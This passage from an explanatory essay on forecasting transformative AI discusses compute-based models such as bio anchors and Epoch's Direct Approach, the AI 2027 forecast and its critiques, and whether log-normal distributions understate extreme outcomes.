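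Even without that complication, the mean would be useless for distributions this wide, and only the percentiles are informative. For an ordinary log-normal with a log standard deviation of s OOM, the mean lies 1.15 × s² OOM above the median. That is about 10 OOM for Barnett's distribution and 29 OOM when s is 5. An unskewed lifetime distribution with a median of 10^27 would have a mean near 10^56, far above the compute of evolution, and the chance of exceeding that mean would be about 4 in a billion.

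#### The resulting dates

Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, according to Epoch AI's summary. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years. Together these trends add up to about 0.4 OOM a year. Each has a ceiling, with spending capped at 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

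The forecast gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. The 10th percentile is 21 years before the median, while the 90th is more than 48 years after it. The ceilings and the "none of these" weight lengthen the late tail, so the distribution of dates is far from the symmetric bell curve that the simple conversion produces.

### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu developed an alternative at Epoch in 2023 that uses no biology. Their Direct Approach estimates the compute needed to train a model whose scientific writing an expert judge could not tell from a human's. The key quantity is K-performance, roughly the number of tokens (word fragments) a judge must read to identify the model's output reliably, which increases as models improve.

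Epoch AI took its distribution for the required K-performance from an internal poll, anchored to the length of a scientific paper. The distribution is log-normal with an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The median is about 21,000 tokens, nearly four times the 5,600 tokens that Epoch estimates for an average paper. The log standard deviation is 0.80 OOM, which gives a 90% interval of about 1,000 to 430,000 tokens.

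A scaling law connects tokens to compute:

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β).

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Even a perfect predictor would have error E. The excess, L − E, measures how much evidence each token gives that a model wrote the text, so the number of tokens an ideal judge needs is proportional to 1/(L − E). Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. If the developer divides it optimally between parameters and data, the excess is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power αβ/(α + β), which is 0.154 with Epoch's central values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. Required compute is therefore proportional to the 6.5th power of the number of tokens the judge needs, and doubling that number takes about 90 times the compute.

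Raising a log-normal quantity to a power gives another log-normal and multiplies its log standard deviation by that power. The 0.80 OOM of disagreement in the poll becomes 5.2 OOM of compute. Human judges are also slower than ideal ones, and Epoch again used a poll to estimate by how much, with a median factor of 53. The spread in that estimate contributes another 4.6 OOM, which gives a combined log standard deviation of about 7 OOM before any uncertainty in the scaling law itself. Very little of that width comes from measurement, and the exponent magnifies any bias in the polls as much as their spread.

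Epoch then lowered the probability that small amounts of compute would be enough, because training runs of around 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI. It used a gradual Bayesian update instead of Cotra's cut-off. Epoch also treated the result as a soft upper bound, because developers may find methods that need less compute than imitating human text. It therefore shrank the distribution toward 10^25 FLOP, multiplying distances from that point on the logarithmic scale by 5/7, which moves 10^35 down to about 10^32. Barnett had made a similar downward adjustment to reach his centre of 10^32.

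The forecast comes from a simulation that draws a compute requirement and a set of growth rates, then finds the first year in which effective compute exceeds the requirement. It gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 91% by 2100. The median is 2029, the 10th percentile is 2025 and the 90th percentile is 2084, so the gap between the median and the 90th percentile is almost fourteen times the gap between the 10th percentile and the median.

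Limits on growth help produce that tail. For instance, the total number of OOM that could be gained from better algorithms follows a log-normal distribution with a median of 5.2 and a 90% interval of about 1.8 to 15. In draws where the limits are low and the requirement is high, effective compute may take many decades to reach the requirement or never reach it.

### How Cotra's forecast has fared

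Alexander argues that Cotra got most of the difficult parts right, including the prediction that progress would follow compute, but that a median in the 2050s no longer looks plausible. Most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model in 2023, and when Crox ran it with Epoch's newer figures, it gave an arrival date of 2030.

The largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match an older system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could optimize directly for a narrow benchmark. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Alexander puts her assumption at about 30% a year and the actual rate at 200%. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra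 and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold (0.56 OOM). Algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap on a log scale. Much of the rest comes from longer training runs, which neither model included.

If transformative AI arrives in 2030, it will fall near the 8th or 9th percentile of Cotra's dates, inside a 90% interval but outside an 80% one. That would count against the forecast without refuting it. But the intervals got their width from the wrong sources of uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, objected that the model was overconfident because it gave single values to inputs that needed distributions, such as algorithmic progress. Cotra had conceded much of this soon after releasing the draft, when she agreed with a reader that proper modeling would include uncertainty about algorithmic progress and that this uncertainty would be "pretty wide".

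A simplified version of the forecast shows how much allowing for uncertainty about growth would have helped. Suppose there were 12 OOM to cover from 2020, with a log standard deviation of 5 OOM. At a fixed 0.56 OOM a year, the chance of covering them by 2030 is 10%, close to Cotra's figure. If growth were known only to within a factor of 2 with 90% confidence, the actual rate of 1.03 OOM a year would fall within that range, at about the 93rd percentile, but the chance by 2030 would rise only to 15%. Using the correct rate would have raised it to 37%. Allowing for uncertainty would have shown readers that the growth rate mattered, but it would have corrected only a small part of the error.

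The choice of anchors is harder to judge. Alexander says it hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and leave a median close to that of the medium-horizon hypothesis. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that two implausible numbers cancelling out is no reason to trust the result. Rough estimation works when each input is off by a factor of about 2, because the errors partly cancel, but it fails if even one input is unconnected to reality. This objection is stronger against the distribution's width than against its median, because removing the lifetime and evolution anchors would barely move the median but would change the tails a great deal.

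The same reply argues that Cotra's framework missed test-time compute, the extra computation an AI model uses while working on an answer. Alexander agrees that the framework didn't measure it, but doubts that this was a major cause of the error.

Cotra's compute requirements have not been tested much so far. GPT-3 used about 10^23 FLOP in 2020. If effective compute grew from there at 1.03 OOM a year, it would pass the short-horizon median of 10^31 around 2028 and the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 around 2031.

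## Whether log-normal distributions make extreme outcomes look too unlikely

Most of the forecasts in the last section put a normal distribution, or something close to one, on the logarithm of required compute. Some forecasters object that this gives too little probability to extreme outcomes, although statisticians class the log-normal as a heavy-tailed distribution.

### Heavy tails and the logarithmic scale

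A tail is heavy if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and thin if it falls faster. The normal distribution has thin tails, so it can understate the chance of extreme values even for ordinary measurements. *Common Probability Distributions*, a chapter in an online book on forecasting, gives the example of women's heights. A normal distribution implies that no woman should be taller than 6 feet 8 inches, but many women are.

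A log-normal distribution has a heavy upper tail, but a power-law tail is heavier. If the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−a), the mean is infinite when a is 1 or less, and the variance is infinite when a is 2 or less. A log-normal's mean and variance are always finite, because the average of Xⁿ is exp(nμ + n²σ²/2), which is finite for every n. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln X.

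Both tails of a log-normal distribution are thin on the logarithmic scale, which is the scale that matters to a forecaster who is uncertain by orders of magnitude. If the forecaster's 90% interval extends one order of magnitude either side of the median, the objection is that an error of two or three orders of magnitude should be more likely than the log-normal implies.

### The case for fatter tails

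On the forum LessWrong, one answer to *What's a good probability distribution family to use for AGI timelines?* calls the log-normal a good first guess but adds that "its tails are too small (at both ends)". It suggests several replacements, not all of which fix both tails. An Erlang distribution, which describes the wait for the kth in a series of random events, makes very short waits more likely than a log-normal does, but its exponential upper tail makes very long waits less likely. A Fréchet distribution, which describes the largest of many random samples, has a power-law upper tail and almost no probability near zero. The log-logistic has heavier tails than the log-normal at both ends, and a generalization of it, the Singh–Maddala distribution, allows one tail to be heavier than the other.

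A distribution with unequal tails on a log scale would suit some forecasts of dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast in 2026 of when AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median was about 4 years away, the 10th percentile about 1 year and the 90th about 25. The 90th percentile is therefore at least 6 times the median, while the median is about 4 times the 10th percentile. In a log-normal distribution, those two ratios would be equal.

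To see how much the choice of curve matters, take three distributions that all have a 90% interval from a tenth of the median to ten times the median. One is log-normal. Another is log-logistic, for which

P(X > k × median) = 1 / (1 + k^β), with β = ln 19 / ln 10 = 1.28.

If a log-logistic distribution puts the odds against exceeding 10 times the median at 19 to 1, each further factor of ten multiplies those odds by 19. In a log-Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the logarithm of the quantity follows a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails follow a power law.

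| Chance of exceeding the median by a factor of | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-normal | 22% | 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Log-logistic | 20% | 5% | 1 in 362 | 1 in 6,860 |
| Student-t on the logarithm | 17% | 5% | 1 in 110 | 1 in 342 |

All three curves are symmetric on the logarithmic scale, so the chances of falling below the median by these factors are the same as the chances of exceeding it by them. Inside the interval the curves differ little, though the heavier-tailed ones put slightly more probability close to the median. The chance of exceeding 100 times the median is 18 times as high under the Student-t curve as under the log-normal.

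The difference also affects how a forecaster should respond to surprising evidence. A forecaster who starts with a chance of 1 in 2.5 million will nearly always conclude that the evidence is mistaken, while one who starts with 1 in 342 could be persuaded by decent evidence.

Fatter tails can make a distribution harder to use. The log-logistic here has a finite mean, 3.9 times the median, but its variance is infinite. The Student-t version has an infinite mean, so the average of a Monte Carlo simulation never converges, even with more draws. It also makes absurdly large values too likely. For the $10 million training run from the first section, it gives a chance of about 1 in 12,000 that the run cost more than $100 quadrillion, which is hundreds of times the world's annual economic output. Anyone using it would have to cut it off somewhere or report only percentiles.

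### Whether data can settle the shape

If one factor in a product has a power-law tail, the product has one too, even if every other factor is log-normal. Its tail is then fatter than a log-normal's. With many factors, the central limit theorem still makes the middle of the distribution approximately log-normal, but the tails converge slowly.

Observed data seldom show clearly which kind of tail they have. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009) reanalysed 24 data sets that researchers had thought followed power laws, including city populations and earthquakes. For many of these, it could not determine whether a power law or a log-normal fitted better. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line and a log-normal is a curve, but a wide log-normal bends gradually. With a 90% interval of a factor of 10 either side of the median, it falls like a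 power law with an exponent of about 1.5 at its 95th percentile and about 2.5 at 100 times the median. Only one observation in 2,000 lies beyond that point, so a sample of a few hundred would rarely reveal the bend.

Firm sizes, the subject of Gibrat's law, are one of the contested cases. In 2001 the economist Robert Axtell found that a power law closely fitted census counts of US firms, which included the small firms that a widely used database had mostly left out, but there were fewer very large firms than the power law implied. Downey, in *The Student-t model of Long-Tailed Distributions*, considers this a persistent problem. Power laws usually fit only the tail, and the most extreme values are rarer than they predict. Log-normals often fit the rest of the distribution but not always the tail. Downey proposes a Student-t distribution for at least some data sets, such as the logarithms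 of US city sizes.

With enough data, an analyst can fit the tail separately. *Making better estimates with scarce information* quotes the researcher David Roodman on doing this for geomagnetic storms. An analyst might take the 300 largest disturbances since 1957 and find which generalized Pareto distribution fits them best. This family of distributions is flexible, so the data help determine how heavy the tail is. Nobody can do this for the compute needed to train transformative AI, because there is no comparable set of past examples.

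A forecaster with no understanding of a process could choose a power law from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* does this to estimate how long rapid AI progress will continue, using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. If the trend is 7 years old, the chance that it lasts more than x further years is 7/(7 + x). That gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years and a 10% chance that it lasts more than another 63. The distribution's mean is infinite, so "about as long again" must refer to the median. The post offers the rule as a default for people who distrust detailed models, but says it is unclear what the power-law assumption would even mean for AI.

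### Width versus shape

A defender of the log-normal can reply that the usual mistake is making the interval too narrow. Making σ 1.5 times larger raises the chance of exceeding 100 times the median from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 70, which is more than the Student-t gives. Compared with switching to a heavier-tailed distribution, widening matters even more near the edge of the interval, where many practical questions lie. Barnett's log-normal for required compute, centred on 10^32 FLOP, gives a 1% chance that 10^25 FLOP would be enough. A log-logistic with the same 90% interval gives 1.5% and the Student-t gives 2.2%, but a log-normal 1.5 times wider gives 6%.

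Besides fattening the tails, the wider curve stretches the 90% interval from a factor of 10 to a factor of 32, leaving 27% of the probability outside the original limits. This is the right correction for a forecaster whose 90% intervals have contained the truth only 73% of the time. A forecaster whose intervals have contained the truth 90% of the time, but whose misses have been enormous, needs a distribution with a different shape.

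However, a forecaster rarely knows σ, and uncertainty about σ changes the shape of the distribution. Suppose an estimate is equally likely to be good to within a factor of 5 or a factor of 20. Averaging the two log-normals puts 5.6% of the probability above 10 times the median, close to the original 5%. But the chance of exceeding 100 times the median is now 1 in 350, almost the same as for the log-logistic, and nearly all of it comes from the wider log-normal.

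If the width σ is uncertain and 1/σ² follows a gamma distribution, a standard choice for an unknown positive number, the result is exactly a Student-t. Three degrees of freedom correspond to having estimated the spread from only four observations, which is more data than many AI forecasts have. A log-normal may therefore describe the uncertainty fairly if σ is right, but have tails that are too thin once the forecaster accounts for σ being a guess. Another answer to the LessWrong question recommends a mixture of log-normals, which would account for much of the uncertainty about σ without producing an infinite mean.

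### The opposite complaint about *AI 2027*

Critics have also argued that log-normals make extreme outcomes look too likely. The forecast behind *AI 2027* estimated when AI would be able to do an AI company's coding much faster and more cheaply than its engineers. It drew its uncertain inputs from log-normal distributions. Two of these inputs were doubling times for AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a person. One was the present doubling time, and the other was the doubling time at the point when AI had mastered RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

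| Doubling time, in months | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At present | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 9 |
| After mastering RE-Bench | 0.5 | 3 | 8 | 18 |

The later distribution has a σ of 1.40, so it is as wide as the log-normal in the tail comparison above. In a comment on the forecast, Peter Johnson argued that this shape greatly exaggerated the chance of very fast doublings compared with an inverse Gaussian distribution of the same mean and variance. The inverse Gaussian is a natural model for a doubling time because it describes how long a quantity that grows at a steady average rate, with random ups and downs, takes to reach a fixed level.

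Eli Lifland, one of the forecast's authors, plotted a log-normal against its matching inverse Gaussian and replied that they looked very similar. Johnson then calculated the matching inverse Gaussian for the later doubling time. Its 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.44 and 18.7 months, very close to the original log-normal's 0.5 and 18. The two distributions differ at the extreme, where the log-normal gives a 0.7% chance of a doubling time under three days and the inverse Gaussian gives about 0.03%. But a chance of under 1% can't account for much of a forecast's early probability.

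Johnson later blamed the distribution's width instead. For an inverse Gaussian to represent doubling sensibly, its mean divided by its second parameter should be well below about 2.9. The ratio is 0.28 for the present doubling time and 6.1 for the later one. Johnson thought that a distribution that wide no longer describes uncertainty about a growth rate, and that the uncertainty itself becomes the main cause of the early arrival dates. In the table, the later doubling time has a longer mean than the present one, but its 10th percentile is only a fifth as long. Ten doublings at that percentile would take 5 months instead of 25. Johnson also thought it was a mistake to put distributions on outcomes such as times rather than on inputs such as compute.

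Widening an input can move a forecast's median as well as its tails. In the *AI 2027* model, faster-than-exponential growth had roughly 40–45% of the probability, exponential growth 45–50% and slower growth 10%. If the faster-than-exponential runs nearly always finish first, the overall median falls somewhere in the earliest 10–20% of the exponential runs. Widening the inputs makes those early runs finish sooner, which moves the overall median earlier.

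### Uncertainty about the model itself

A computational physicist, writing under a pseudonym, went through the *AI 2027* code and largely set the log-normals aside. The physicist's main objection was to the growth curves, above all the one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, infinitely many doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T.

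With T at 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When another critic reduced the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035. A distribution for T only changes the date when the horizon becomes infinite, and the model treated the 10% as certain. The physicist also fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the same data. They fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one implied an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

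Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the physicist a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and agreed to fix most of them. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland defended giving substantial probability to a faster-than-exponential curve and doubted that anyone could forecast such things by simple extrapolation alone. He conceded that the model's many free parameters were a reason to distrust its result. In a revised version of the model, the 10% has its own distribution.

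The replacement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), put the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the old model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Its forecast was still very sensitive to how the time horizon grows. The evaluation group METR examined the model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) and counted 33 parameters. Changing one of them, which controls whether growth is faster than exponential, could move the forecast date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. Choosing between a log-normal and a log-logistic for the other inputs is unlikely to matter as much.

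By August 2026 the forecasters had reduced their reliance on that parameter. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue, and combined them with the time-horizon method in a weighted mixture. The model's output was a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. In the update, Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80% because he thought they were still too confident, which roughly doubled the chance of arrival after January 2035. His reasons included bottlenecks and unknown factors missing from the model, which no distribution on its existing inputs would have covered.

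The next big surprise came in November and was in the other direction. Using METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. One result beyond the 96th percentile doesn't show that the tails were too thin. Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong parameter values and flaws in the model's structure as explanations, but reached no firm conclusion.

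They then kept the model's existing parameter distributions and discarded the simulation runs that didn't match the new estimate. The remaining runs gave a median of February 2027 for AI that could replace the best human AI researchers. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 made the forecast later, because it implied slower growth between the two dates.

This kind of filtering makes the shape of the tails matter much more, because the forecast now depends on runs that were originally unlikely. Suppose new evidence shows that the quantity in the earlier comparison is more than 100 times the old median. Under the log-normal, it is probably only a little more than 100 times, with a new median of 131 times the old one. The new median is 172 times the old one under the log-logistic and about 370 times under the Student-t.
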